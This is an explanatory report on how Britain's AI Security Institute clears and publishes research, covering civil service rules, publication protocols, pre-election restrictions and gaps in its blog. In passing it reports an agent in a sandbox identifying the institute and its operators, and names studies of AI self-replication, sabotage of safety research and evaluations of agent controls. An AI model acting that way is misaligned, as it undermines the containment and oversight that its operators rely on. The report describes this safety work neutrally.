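# What government AI safety institutes publish: clearance rules, test results and open-source tools

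## What is a government AI safety institute, and what does it publish?

A government AI safety institute is a public body whose scientists study what the most advanced AI systems can do, how they go wrong and how people might misuse them. The staff test AI models, look for ways to make them safer, and report to ministers and allied governments. They also publish, though how much varies widely by country. Britain opened the first such institute in November 2023, and the United States soon followed with one inside its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The American institute has since been succeeded by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also at NIST. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain, including France and Japan.

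Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most of any government AI safety institute. It states on its government page that its mission is to equip governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...". Much of that understanding comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. In one kind, researchers put a model inside a simulated computer network and record how far it gets through the defences. AISI concentrates on frontier models, the most capable at any given time, and often tests them before public release.

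### From taskforce to institute

AISI began as a small team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, joined the government in June 2023 to lead it. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth recalled that the department had one AI researcher at the time, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the Secretary of State. The team was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and later the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*.

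The UK government founded the institute because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 took it by surprise. In the foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Ministers wanted their own people to assess what such systems could do. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the Secretary of State (Donelan, 2023). The institute opened on 2 November, during the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The government's launch notice, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described this as putting the taskforce "on a permanent footing".

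Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that AISI took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while DSIT kept responsibility for two policy functions: finding uses for AI in public services and building up Britain's AI capabilities. From the start, then, AISI neither made policy nor regulated anyone. An organisation with no policy to defend can more easily report its findings impartially, although the minister above it may well have a policy that those findings help or hurt. The Center for AI Safety listed four subjects for AISI's evaluations: misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of human control over them.

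The institute grew quickly by government standards. Hogarth counted more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024. The AI Security Institute now reports over 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. In October 2026 the Chancellor added £120 million. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money is for testing new systems, doing research and developing technical standards.

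### Testing by invitation

Despite that funding, AISI depends on developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic choosing to give it access for pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a model before its public release. No British law requires them to, and AISI has no power to stop a release if it finds problems. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work "invaluable" but noted that AISI "is not a regulator". They wrote that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee put the lack of statutory powers over model access second on a list of ten gaps in the British system.

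AISI temporarily lost access to new American models in the autumn of 2026. Politico reported in September that the White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, restoring access took 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters dispatch relaying the Telegraph's report of the reversal, adds that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet responded to questions. The public account therefore rests largely on press reports, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri reasonably conclude that AISI can no longer assume it will have privileged access.

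AISI needs the goodwill of the firms whose products it writes about for its next round of tests. This gives it a reason to stay on decent terms with them, which is relevant when reading its published test results, whether or not it has ever changed what AISI publishes.

### A new name and a new department

The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and older papers and web pages still use that name. Peter Kyle, the minister then in charge, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

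Kyle presented this as a change of label. In a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he maintained that the team had "always focussed on" these priorities, and that its work had never centred on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. But the institute did gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and Kyle named several partners for it in defence and intelligence, where secrecy is normal, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. He also promised that AISI's research on models "will be shared with our allies", which does not commit the institute to publishing it.

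The second, larger change came on 21 July 2026, when the government announced that it would abolish DSIT and hand its functions to other departments. Science and innovation went to the business department and online safety to the culture department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) describes the Cabinet Office as a ministerial department that supports the work of the Prime Minister. The reorganisation also created an AI Taskforce to drive the government's overall AI strategy, which is unrelated to the similarly named taskforce of 2023. The footer of AISI's website still places the institute in DSIT.

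AISI's parent department supplies the minister who answers for its work in Parliament and the press office that writes announcements and deals with journalists. Together they have a large say in how the public first hears about anything AISI does. The UK government's press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, is a typical example. "Plan for Change" is the Labour government's name for its own programme, and the release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests, on using AI to help the economy grow. Combining the two announcements is normal practice for a press office, though a scientist would probably have kept them separate. Since July 2026, the minister and the press office have both been much closer to the Prime Minister than before.

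### Two ways of working

Machine learning researchers publish early and in the open. They typically post a finished paper online as a preprint, a version anyone can read before a journal or conference has reviewed it, and often put the code in a public repository so that others can rerun the experiments and find mistakes. Hiring committees and funders judge researchers by the papers they have signed, so a result that outsiders can't read does little for a career. Company laboratories have become more guarded than universities, but their researchers still expect to publish. AISI recruits from this research community. One of its research directors, Chris Summerfield, runs a laboratory at the University of Oxford, and another, Pawan Mudigonda, came from Google DeepMind. In October 2024 Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist, signed a post on AISI's site explaining why he had joined and why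 other technical people should.

In the civil service, by contrast, what officials learn or write at work is official information, and they may not release it without authority. They must also be politically impartial, which means serving a government of either party equally well and saying nothing in public that would cast doubt on this. AISI started under the Conservatives and continued under Labour. By long custom, ministers speak for their departments because they must answer to Parliament. When the institute opened, Donelan wrote to the chair of a House of Lords committee about it, and when it changed its name, Kyle wrote to the chair of a Commons committee. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, took questions on AI risk from senior MPs in person, and one of them posted the exchange the same day (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If a named official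 publishes an awkward finding, the minister in effect has to answer for it.

Both habits are reasonable, but they conflict when the two groups have to produce a document together. A researcher who tests an American company's new model sees the result as a measurement to be published. Once the government publishes it, the result is also a statement by the British state about a foreign firm's product. Hogarth's progress report gives an insider's view of the early months. He described the aim as "a startup inside the government" that could "ship fast and iterate", and left readers "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome". As chair, Hogarth was trying to attract recruits, and he gave no details, so the report is weak evidence about any specific obstacle. It does suggest that the friction was real enough for him to joke about it in an official publication.

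### Five kinds of output

The AI Security Institute (AISI) produces five kinds of output: research papers, blog posts, test results on models, software, and advice to ministers. These are hard to tell apart on its website, which lists nearly everything under the heading "Blog". The list includes about two dozen items from 2024 and about forty from January to October 2026. Some work appears in more than one form.

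Research papers report a study and its methods under the names of the people who did it. In December 2025, for example, *Science* published an AISI study that used large-scale experiments to examine how conversational AI persuades people. AISI posted a plainer account the same day.

Blog posts take less work to write and reach more readers. Many announce partnerships and grants, but some report experiments that might otherwise stay in a team's internal notes. In April 2026, AISI's engineers described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself). They ran it inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to reveal nothing about its surroundings. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

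Unlike both of these, test results concern a particular company's product. In a typical example from spring 2026, AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. It found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the solver must recover a hidden piece of text, and significant improvement on simulated multi-step cyber-attacks. Such a result can help people defend networks, but it can also interest attackers. The company may or may not welcome it, and ministers may have to respond to it.

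The best-known software is Inspect, a framework for writing and running evaluations. AISI made it open source in 2024, so anyone can read, use and change the code. "I'm not sure how common it is for governments to ship open-source software," Hogarth wrote at the time. Releasing software also creates an obligation that publishing a paper does not, because people who build on it expect someone to keep fixing it.

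Advice to ministers differs from the institutes' other work because officials write it for a handful of readers and most of it never leaves government. One exception, from the end of November 2026, is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a briefing from AISI's two directors on the growing risks of AI. It became public because Burnham asked the institute to publish it, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

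## Who has to approve what a government researcher publishes?

A researcher at the AI Security Institute (AISI) who wants to publish a paper needs the department's approval, and one who wants to talk to a journalist about it needs the minister's. Officials call this approval clearance, and the requirement comes from rules that bind all civil servants. It is unclear whether AISI has published its own clearance procedure. One of its job advertisements, *Expression of Interest*, offers "Opportunities to publish and collaborate externally" and refers applicants to the Civil Service Code, but doesn't specify who approves a paper. Outsiders have to infer the process from the general rules, which cover only some of the steps.

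### What the codes require

The Civil Service Code forms part of every civil servant's contract. Under the current text, dated March 2015, officials must not "disclose official information without authority" and must have "Ministerial authorisation for any contact with the media". But they must also "handle information as openly as possible within the legal framework", and they must not "ignore inconvenient facts" when advising ministers. A researcher who believes that managers are breaking the code by withholding a finding can complain inside the department and then to the Civil Service Commission. If that fails and the researcher can't accept the instruction, they have to resign. The duty not to disclose still applies after they leave AISI, so resigning doesn't free them to publish, apart from whatever protection whistleblowing law gives.

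The Civil Service Management Code (2016), which governs how departments employ their staff, sets more detailed rules. Officials must "clear in advance material for publication" with their department or agency if it draws on official information or experience. This covers almost anything an AISI scientist would write about the job, including a blog post or a conference talk. Contact with the media needs the minister's approval "unless a specific delegation or dispensation has been agreed", and such a dispensation can cover a whole group of jobs.

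As written, the rules do not require a minister to approve a scientific paper. But a department can choose to send papers to its minister. Its officials work for that minister, so it is fairly safe to infer that they are unlikely to publish over an objection. The 2016 text seems to be current. The Civil Service has kept a log of changes on the code's web page since 2013, and the only entry after the 2016 text, from January 2026, concerns the page's summary.

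The media rule caused a row when the government added it to the Civil Service Code in 2015. Public Sector Executive's *Downing Street defends Civil Service gag order* described it as an order to more than 400,000 people not to talk to reporters without approval from the top. The Cabinet Office replied that officials already had to clear material for publication. Press Gazette reported that Francis Maude, then the responsible minister, made much the same argument in a letter to the unions. Neither side disputed that publications needed clearance.

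The argument came back ten years later, when internal guidance issued in 2025 barred senior officials from speaking at certain events. The cabinet secretary, Sir Chris Wormald, confirmed that scientific and medical experts could continue their public and media engagements (Markson, 2025, *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public*). AISI's scientists presumably count as such experts. The Institute for Government, a think tank, welcomed that assurance in a letter in July but complained of the guidance's "chilling effect". The minister for the Cabinet Office, Nick Thomas-Symonds, replied in October that ministers "should be the primary voice for the government" and that events with journalists present might need further approval. Journalists attend many machine learning conferences, so those might need it too.

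Press officers must also follow the Government Communication Service's propriety guidance (2020). They may not use public money "primarily or solely to meet party political objectives", although the governing party may gain some incidental benefit from their work. This test is loose enough to allow a release like the "Plan for Change" one on AISI's new name. The guidance protects the public from party propaganda, but it gives researchers little help if they merely dislike how a press officer has described their work.

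Breaking any of these rules is normally a disciplinary matter. The criminal law, including the Official Secrets Acts, protects only certain categories of official information, and the Management Code requires departments to remind staff of this when they join and leave. The 1989 Act covers subjects such as defence, intelligence and international relations. It would not cover an ordinary paper on how to evaluate language models, but it might well cover details of a cyber test that AISI ran with an intelligence agency.

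### The social research protocol

One group of government researchers, the social researchers in departments, has something close to a right to publish. Their professional body, Government Social Research, summarises its current publication protocol as saying that departments will make the products of social research publicly available and release them promptly. The normal limit is 12 weeks from the day the department agrees the final draft.

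The 2015 edition, Government Social Research's *Publishing research and analysis in government*, describes the process in more detail, and the current version largely keeps its principles. The permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, appoints a named person to decide whether a piece of work falls under the protocol and to make sure colleagues follow it. This is normally the department's head of profession for social research, so a researcher decides on release and must consult the press office but doesn't need its permission.

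Ministers have no veto under the protocol. They learn of the intention to publish before the work starts, and officials may brief them on findings at any point. They can also have the release timed to coincide with an announcement, within the 12 weeks. The 2015 edition allows "no opportunity – or perception of opportunity" for anyone to alter, withhold or delay findings for political reasons. But it exempts work whose publication would threaten national security, destabilise the economy or "otherwise not be in the public interest", and departments may also leave out work of poor quality. A minister could try to apply the public-interest exemption very broadly.

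Enforcement of the protocol is weak. When an MP asked what happens if a department breaks it, the Treasury mentioned no penalty. Its answer, copied in Parallel Parliament's *Government*, says that staff who miss the 12-week limit must notify the head of profession and record why. Heads of profession report on delays to a board, which can refer bad cases to more senior boards.

The newest requirement, announced in the Government Office for Science's *Improving the transparency of scientific evidence* (2022), is that researchers must publish their protocols and analysis plans before starting a study, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result quietly. The Cabinet Office (2025) reported in its annual statement on research integrity that it had started 65 research projects in 2024–25 and published a protocol for three. Two years earlier, it had published protocols for 21 out of 182. The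 UK Committee on Research Integrity's *Review of annual statements on research integrity 2025 Government departments* (2025) had noted that the department planned a regular process for clearing research plans for publication.

The protocol probably covers some of AISI's work, but not most of it. Agencies and arm's-length public bodies are exempt, but AISI is not, because it is part of a ministerial department. Whether the protocol applies therefore depends on the subject of the research. The 2015 edition defines research as systematic data collection, by scientific methods, to produce robust information on "an issue, policy or group of the population". AISI's experiments on how chatbots persuade people fit this definition well.

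A test of a model's hacking ability isn't social research on any ordinary reading of the definition, and neither is a paper on training methods. RealityTest is harder to classify. The AI Security Institute released it in June 2026 as a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, for whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. It measures the behaviour of models, but builds on the ways real users question them. These classifications are inferences from the definition, and a head of profession might classify the work differently.

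Technical research has looser rules. Sedley (2016) reproduced the main ones in *Missing Evidence*, an inquiry into delays in publishing government research. Guidelines from 2010 ask departments to publish scientific evidence and analysis "as soon as possible" but set no deadline. A separate set of principles from the same year allows exceptions for "over-riding reasons, such as national security or the facilitation of a crime". AISI could reasonably cite either reason for a study that might help someone build a weapon. But researchers with a harmless technical paper that embarrasses somebody have no 12-week limit to cite.

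### From draft to publication

Suppose an AISI team studies whether people follow medical advice from a chatbot, writes a paper, and wants a press release to go with it. The social research protocol applies because the study is about people's behaviour, so published rules cover more of the steps than they would for a technical paper. The table lists the steps for the paper, then those for the press release. "Documented" means that a published rule requires the step, and "inferred" means that the step is a guess based on how departments usually work.

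| Step | Who signs off | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The team proposes the study | The head of profession decides whether the protocol applies, and officials inform the minister | Documented |
| 2. The team publishes its research plan | Not specified | Requirement documented, but often ignored |
| 3. Colleagues check the draft for mistakes and for dangerous detail | Probably a research director | Inferred |
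| 4. Outside experts review the draft and the team revises it | The research lead | Review documented as good practice; sign-off inferred |
| 5. The team asks to publish | The department; within AISI, probably a director | Approval documented; the person inferred |
| 6. The paper goes online or to a journal | Nobody further | Partly documented |
| 7. Press officers draft a release | The research lead approves the wording | Documented |
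| 8. Someone checks it for party politics | Probably a senior press officer | Rule documented; the person inferred |
| 9. The release gains a quotation from the minister | The minister | Inferred |
| 10. Officials choose a date | Advisers in 10 Downing Street | Testimony from 2016 |
| 11. A researcher gives interviews | The minister, unless a standing dispensation applies | Documented |

Step 5 determines whether the paper is published, and the public rules are vaguest about it. The Management Code requires the department's approval but doesn't specify who gives it or how quickly. Under the Code, AISI could let a research director approve routine papers in an afternoon, or send every paper up through several layers of officials to the minister's private office. If the study used a model that wasn't yet public, its developer might also want to see the draft.

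Once the department has agreed, publishing in a journal is comparatively easy. Civil servants normally need the head of their department to approve any deal with a private publisher, but the Management Code makes an exception for learned journals and conference proceedings. The Crown owns the copyright in work that officials do as part of their job, so AISI can license a paper to a publisher but can't transfer the copyright. The National Archives explains the rules in its guidance *Publication of articles written by ministers and civil servants*. Peer review adds time before the 12-week period starts, because that period runs from the final draft. Under the Government Social Research protocol, reviewers have up to a month, and authors then have up to another month to revise.

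More people have a say over the press release than over the paper, and they want different things from it. Step 7 is the researchers' main safeguard. Under the 2015 edition of the protocol, the research lead signs off a release about findings and must also clear a policy announcement that refers to research published alongside it. A team that had done purely technical work would have to rely on the press office's goodwill or on more general standards. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2025) has such standards for the public use of statistics, data and wider analysis, and describes them as relevant to communications staff, ministers and special advisers as well as analysts.

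The date in step 10 depends on the Grid, the schedule Downing Street uses to space out government announcements. Fiona Fox runs the Science Media Centre, which puts journalists in touch with scientists. She told Sedley that no report could come out without a slot on the Grid. In her account, political advisers held back one report on animal research because it clashed with the prime minister's "Alzheimer's Week". They delayed a 200-page report on mental health because two of its pages linked depression to the recession and a big speech on the economy was due. Her evidence is ten years old, and she was describing reports, whereas a preprint with no press release might escape notice. But AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, which includes Downing Street.

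### Does clearance delay research or bury it?

People who defend the system often argue that clearance delays research but seldom stops it. The best-known evidence for this is an inquiry for Sense about Science, a group that campaigns for government to publish its evidence. Sir Stephen Sedley, a former appeal judge and one of the group's trustees, led the inquiry. He and two of the group's staff took written submissions and interviewed researchers, officials and politicians. They sent freedom of information requests to 24 ministerial departments and two agencies, asking for all the research each had commissioned over two years. They also examined nine cases of alleged delay or censorship, most of which the press had already reported.

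Only four departments and the two agencies answered the requests with full lists. Ten departments, including the Cabinet Office, replied that finding the information would cost too much because it was spread across many files. Officials told the inquiry that they sometimes couldn't find work their own department had done. Sedley used the term "ghost research" for studies that are lost when the only official who knows about them changes jobs.

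Sedley found "no recent evidence of the indefinite suppression of research", but good evidence of delay. A review of food banks for the environment department shows the harm a delay can do. A steering committee approved it in June 2013, but the department didn't publish it until the following February. During the delay, the welfare minister, Lord Freud, argued that more people were using food banks because there were more food banks to use. The unpublished review pointed instead to sudden financial crisis, often connected with changes to benefits. The department blamed quality checks for the delay, but the authors recalled that the first peer review had been positive and that worries about policy came later.

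In another case, the BBC alleged in March 2014 that Downing Street was blocking an analysis of immigration and jobs. Government sources replied that the analysis wasn't finished. The Home Office published it two days later.

A less clear case was a University of Sheffield study that modelled a minimum price for alcohol. It came out on the day the government rejected the policy, but the researchers explained that they had agreed to this timing from the start. Sedley also found that departments had published some awkward research without trouble. One project examined how well organisations were prepared for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorism, and some people feared that even its questions would expose weaknesses. The researchers and officials had met early on to settle the questions, the methods and how to present the findings, and the work appeared promptly and in full.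 This is an encouraging precedent for AISI, whose research on dangerous capabilities raises the same worry.

Some who gave evidence thought the problem was minor or out of date. Dame Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, believed that clearer rules had largely dealt with it. David Walker of the Academy of Social Sciences reasonably objected that anecdotes couldn't show the problem was systemic. Times Higher Education's *Publish research promptly, not when it suits you, ministers told* (2016) reported "widespread examples" of political delay, but nine cases chosen because they had caused controversy can't show how common delay is. Sedley himself thought departments probably published most external studies without undue delay.

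The government came closest to replying to the inquiry in June 2017, when Lord Krebs, who had contributed to it, raised government-commissioned research in the House of Lords. Lord Young of Cookham answered for the government that responsibility lay with the department that had commissioned the work, and that the protocol already required publication as soon as possible. He added that the Government Digital Service and various departments were taking forward "a number of the recommendations", according to Parallel Parliament's *Government-commissioned Research Debate* (2017). He presumably meant Sedley's recommendations, the first of which was a central public register of all commissioned research. The Cabinet Office opened a public register in March 2025, but it covers only evaluations of government policies and programmes.

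Sedley's finding on suppression supports the optimistic view less than it seems to, at least for AISI, because he studied research that departments had commissioned from outsiders and deliberately excluded work by their own staff. Outsiders can object publicly if a department withholds their work. In 2007 the Home Office declined to publish a University of Bristol study that opposed raising the minimum age for marriage visas, and the researchers published it independently. AISI's employees couldn't lawfully do the same without permission.

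Publication went worse in the one case where a department treated a study as an internal paper. The environment department released its report on the rural effects of fracking only after someone formally requested it, and then with large parts blacked out. The Information Commissioner ordered the department to release the full text, which came out about 18 months after the first request. Because ten departments couldn't list their own research, a suppressed study would have been very hard for Sedley to find.

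More recent Cabinet Office figures show a similar pattern. The department completed 40 research projects in 2024–25, some in-house and some commissioned, and published the results of 12. Five more were awaiting sign-off or publication. For another 11 it gave a reason for not publishing, such as national security, commercial confidentiality or limits on sharing data. Its table lists 24 projects under "no reason provided", but the rows add up to 40 only if those 24 include the 12 published projects. If that is right, the department neither published nor explained the other 12.

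Some of the 12 may have been trivial, or their authors may never have got round to publishing them, and the share of projects published has risen from 4% two years earlier. Still, it is not rare for work to go unpublished in the department that AISI has now joined. The view that clearance mostly delays publication seems sound for studies by researchers outside government, but it is unproven for work by officials, and these figures are some evidence against it.

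Delay also does more harm in AISI's field than in most. A 12-week delay matters little for a study of drug laws, but a test result published 12 weeks late may describe a model that its developer has already replaced. People will have had to decide whether to rely on that model without seeing the result.

No comparable figures for AISI seem to exist. The government's collection of annual research integrity statements, *Implementing the Concordat to Support Research Integrity within government*, included none from DSIT, AISI's former parent department, when it was last updated in September 2025, though the collection can lag behind what departments publish. The Cabinet Office produces a research integrity statement, so AISI's projects could in principle appear in its future totals.

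## What can the institute publish before an election?

In the weeks before a British election, called the pre-election period or, by an older name, purdah, civil servants have to limit announcements and publicity as well as follow the usual clearance rules. AISI has been through one general election, on 4 July 2024. During the campaign it kept updating its software but posted nothing on its blog. The written rules appear to have allowed slightly more than that.

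### The rules for the 2024 general election

The Cabinet Office's *General election guidance 2024* took effect at one minute past midnight on 25 May, three days after Rishi Sunak called the election, and covered every UK civil servant. It added to their ordinary duty to be politically impartial by requiring departments to avoid publicity that even appears to draw the public's attention away from the campaign.

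The rule against competing with candidates for attention restricts a research institute more than the duty of impartiality does. A test result can be neutral between the parties and still draw news coverage away from the candidates. The Cabinet Office also warned that material most people normally accept as objective "may generate criticism" when feelings are strong.

Routine work continues, so AISI's scientists could go on running experiments throughout the campaign. International business also continues as normal, which would include joint work with the American institute. Officials must still answer freedom of information requests by the legal deadlines and have "no general power to defer a decision". A journalist who asked for an unpublished test result in the first week of the campaign would normally be due a reply before polling day, although it might be a refusal.

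Section I of the guidance, on communications, lets press officers keep issuing routine factual press notices, such as regular statistics and reports that a department must publish. For other routine factual publications, officials decide case by case with the department's head of communications, who considers the subject and the intended audience. Officials treat blogs and social media similarly, except that any blog commenting on government policies must stop until after the vote.

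Material already online can stay up, and staff can correct it, but they must not draw further attention to it. For example, an AISI researcher could fix an error in a blog post from May, but the institute shouldn't promote the post again in June. Officials should also decline invitations to events where someone might ask them about future policy or a public controversy. That probably rules out a panel on AI regulation, but not a workshop on how to score model answers.

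Section K deals with statistics, and the same principles apply to social research and "other government analytical services". A regular release goes ahead if the department announced its exact date in advance. If the department announced only a week or month, the release must wait until after the vote. Other releases count as ad hoc, and a department may issue them only in exceptional circumstances and with the approval of the National Statistician, who heads the UK Statistics Authority.

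Regular surveys can continue, but officials must postpone or abandon a new one that might cause controversy or relate to an election issue. Civil servants should limit their comments on a release to "the most basic factual clarification", although they can answer questions about methods. On that basis, an AISI scientist could explain how a test worked but not why the result was worrying.

These rules suit a statistics office, which publishes on a set schedule. A machine learning team posts a paper when it is finished, so nearly everything AISI publishes would count as ad hoc under Section K. But Section K may not cover all of AISI's work. "Analytical services" in government usually means economists, statisticians and similar professions, and a team that tests whether language models can hack into networks doesn't obviously belong among them. That team's work may be subject only to the more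 flexible rules in Section I.

### Applying the rules to four cases

Suppose that in June 2024 AISI had finished a paper on how to calculate the uncertainty in test scores and wanted to post it on arXiv, the main preprint site in the field. (It did release a similar statistical framework, HiBayES, in May 2025.) Under Section I the case for publishing is strong, because the subject is dry, the readers are specialists, and the paper wouldn't draw attention away from any candidate. Under Section K the paper would be ad hoc, and the authors would struggle to find anything exceptional about it. A sensible compromise would be to post it without a press release or social media campaign. But a cautious official might well ask them to wait, since a few weeks' delay is easier to defend than an awkward headline.

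A blog post on a named model would be much harder to publish, because it might attract journalists and would concern a foreign company's product. The institute was also Sunak's project, so a post that showed it doing well could look like help for the governing party. AISI would very probably have to wait unless people needed to act on the finding immediately, since the guidance lets departments use their digital channels normally in an emergency. It could still share the result privately with the developer and ministers at any time.

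The rules are clearest about a new survey on AI and voting. AISI would have to postpone or abandon it because it relates directly to the election. This would hinder research, since a campaign is the best time to study how voters use chatbots. AISI later published a study of that subject, in September 2025.

No rule mentions software packages. The closest one allows "planned functional and technical development" of existing websites, and a new version of a programming tool seems at least as harmless, because only its users are likely to notice. A launch with a ministerial quotation would be different. AISI evidently thought updates to Inspect were acceptable, since its changelog records eight releases between 29 May and 25 June 2024.

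Some of those releases only fixed bugs, but others added a good deal. The first included two new benchmarks. The version from mid-June let users run a model's code inside a sandbox and came with an example based on capture-the-flag hacking puzzles. So a British government body published new material for testing AI models' hacking skills less than three weeks before a general election, apparently without difficulty.

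### The 95-day gap in the blog

The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists no blog posts between 20 May and 23 August 2024, a gap of 95 days. No later gap has been as long. An older list of AISI's research posts, whose latest entry dates from September 2024, has the same gap, so AISI is unlikely to have published something that summer and deleted it later.

AISI doesn't seem to have posted any research papers during the campaign either. This is harder to confirm, because arXiv doesn't require authors to list their employer in a searchable form, and a paper with a university lead author is easy to miss.

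Only 41 of the 95 days in the gap fall in the election period. The restrictions ended with the vote, and another 49 days passed before the next post. If a lot of finished work had been waiting for clearance, some of it should have appeared in the second week of July.

The post that ended the gap described projects AISI was planning on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Judging by its subject, the post doesn't seem to have been held over from the spring. A late-September post on question-and-answer tests is more likely to have been delayed, since it drew on "months of using this method", but it appeared more than eleven weeks after the vote.

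AISI had an earlier gap of the same length, with no general election to explain it. Its list of organisational posts has nothing between 2 November 2023 and 5 February 2024, also 95 days, and its research list begins only on 9 February 2024. The comparison is imperfect because AISI described its website as "brand-new" on 20 May 2024, so it must have copied the earlier posts from elsewhere and may have left some out. But the gap does suggest that in its first year the institute could easily go three months without a blog post.

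There are several other possible explanations for the silence. One is that AISI, with a team of about 30 technical staff, may have had little left to publish. It had just released an interim international report on AI safety on 17 May and three posts on 20 May: a progress report, a set of test results and the announcement of an office in San Francisco. These came just before the international AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May, which the election announcement overshadowed, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*.

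After the vote, Labour replaced the Conservatives. *The new UK government's stance on AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses what the new ministers intended to do, which was also unclear to AISI's staff. New ministers need briefing before they can approve anything sensitive, and by the time they had settled in it was August, when much of Whitehall is on holiday. Releases of the Inspect software also slowed, from eight during the election period to one in July. The restrictions had ended by then, so something else must have caused that slowdown, and it could have affected the blog too.

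The guidance probably discouraged posts in June, particularly about named models. It can't directly explain why the gap continued into July and August, and nothing public shows that AISI had a finished post it couldn't release. Internal clearance records might settle the question, but without them the gap is only weak evidence of how strictly AISI applied the rules.

### Why local elections are different

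Britain holds local elections most years, usually in May, and the Cabinet Office issues separate guidance for them. The national government stays in office whatever the result, so its business can continue. Under the Cabinet Office's *May 2025 Elections* (2025), civil servants took special care in the three weeks before the vote, mainly with announcements that could affect the local campaigns. They also had to consider whether postponing an announcement might itself influence the result.

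The local guidance is also less strict about research and does not ban ad hoc releases. Social researchers follow their usual code and publication protocol, so the normal 12-week limit still applies. The warning about competing with candidates for attention appears only in the advice on public consultations.

The Cabinet Office's *May 2026 Elections* (2026) explains more precisely what might make an announcement sensitive. Officials should consider whether it has a local dimension, whether it could particularly affect an area that is voting, and whether it concerns matters that candidates are likely to raise or that the elected bodies are responsible for. Publishing a test of an American model's hacking ability would normally raise none of these concerns, while announcing where a data centre will be built would probably raise at least one.

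That year's guidance also covered the elections to the Scottish and Welsh parliaments, so special care began on 26 March for Scotland and 8 April for Wales, before the period for local elections started on 16 April.

AISI's output fits this difference. The table compares what it published in the three-week periods before local elections with what it published in the period before the general election. Inspect's release dates for 2025 and 2026 come from AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), the software's entry in a copy of the Python package index, where programmers download it.

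| Vote | Pre-election period | AISI blog posts | Inspect releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local elections, 2 May 2024 | 11 April to 2 May | 1 | 3 |
| General election, 4 July 2024 | 25 May to 4 July | 0 | 8 |
| Local elections, 1 May 2025 | 10 April to 1 May | 1 or 2 | 7 |
| Local, Scottish and Welsh elections, 7 May 2026 | 16 April to 7 May (local period only) | At least 6 | 13 |

The single post from spring 2024 announced Inspect, which AISI made public on 21 April, ten days into the period of special care set by the Cabinet Office's *May 2024 Elections* (2024). AISI could therefore launch a new product, with a blog post, shortly before a local vote. This is the most useful comparison with the general election, because it involves the same institute under the same ministers only a few weeks earlier.

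On 11 April 2025, AISI published a post about how to evaluate controls on AI agents. RepliBench, a benchmark for whether AI systems could copy themselves without human help, has no date on the list but appears between posts from 11 April and 6 May. One or two posts in three weeks was roughly normal for AISI at the time, so this shows only that the local rules didn't stop AISI from publishing technical work.

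The evidence from 2026 is stronger. AISI published four technical posts between 20 and 28 April, including one on whether AI models would sabotage safety research. Its evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is also undated, but it is listed between posts from 28 April and 5 May, which fall within the local pre-election period. On 5 May, two days before the vote, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft. So the institute was willing to publish test results about a named model and announce an agreement with a large American company at the end of a local campaign.

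The higher count in 2026 partly reflects AISI's growth. It doesn't show what the institute would do at the next general election, because none has taken place since it began publishing at this rate. A six-week pause would now delay far more work than it did in 2024, and several of the models AISI was testing might be on sale before it could publish the results.

### The dispute over outside academics

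Overcautious officials can make the rules stricter than the Cabinet Office intended. In the best-documented example, *pre election period* (Fox, 2024), a message to scientists and press officers on 23 May, described "a steady mission creep" in which people were telling researchers at universities and research institutes not to speak to the media before elections.

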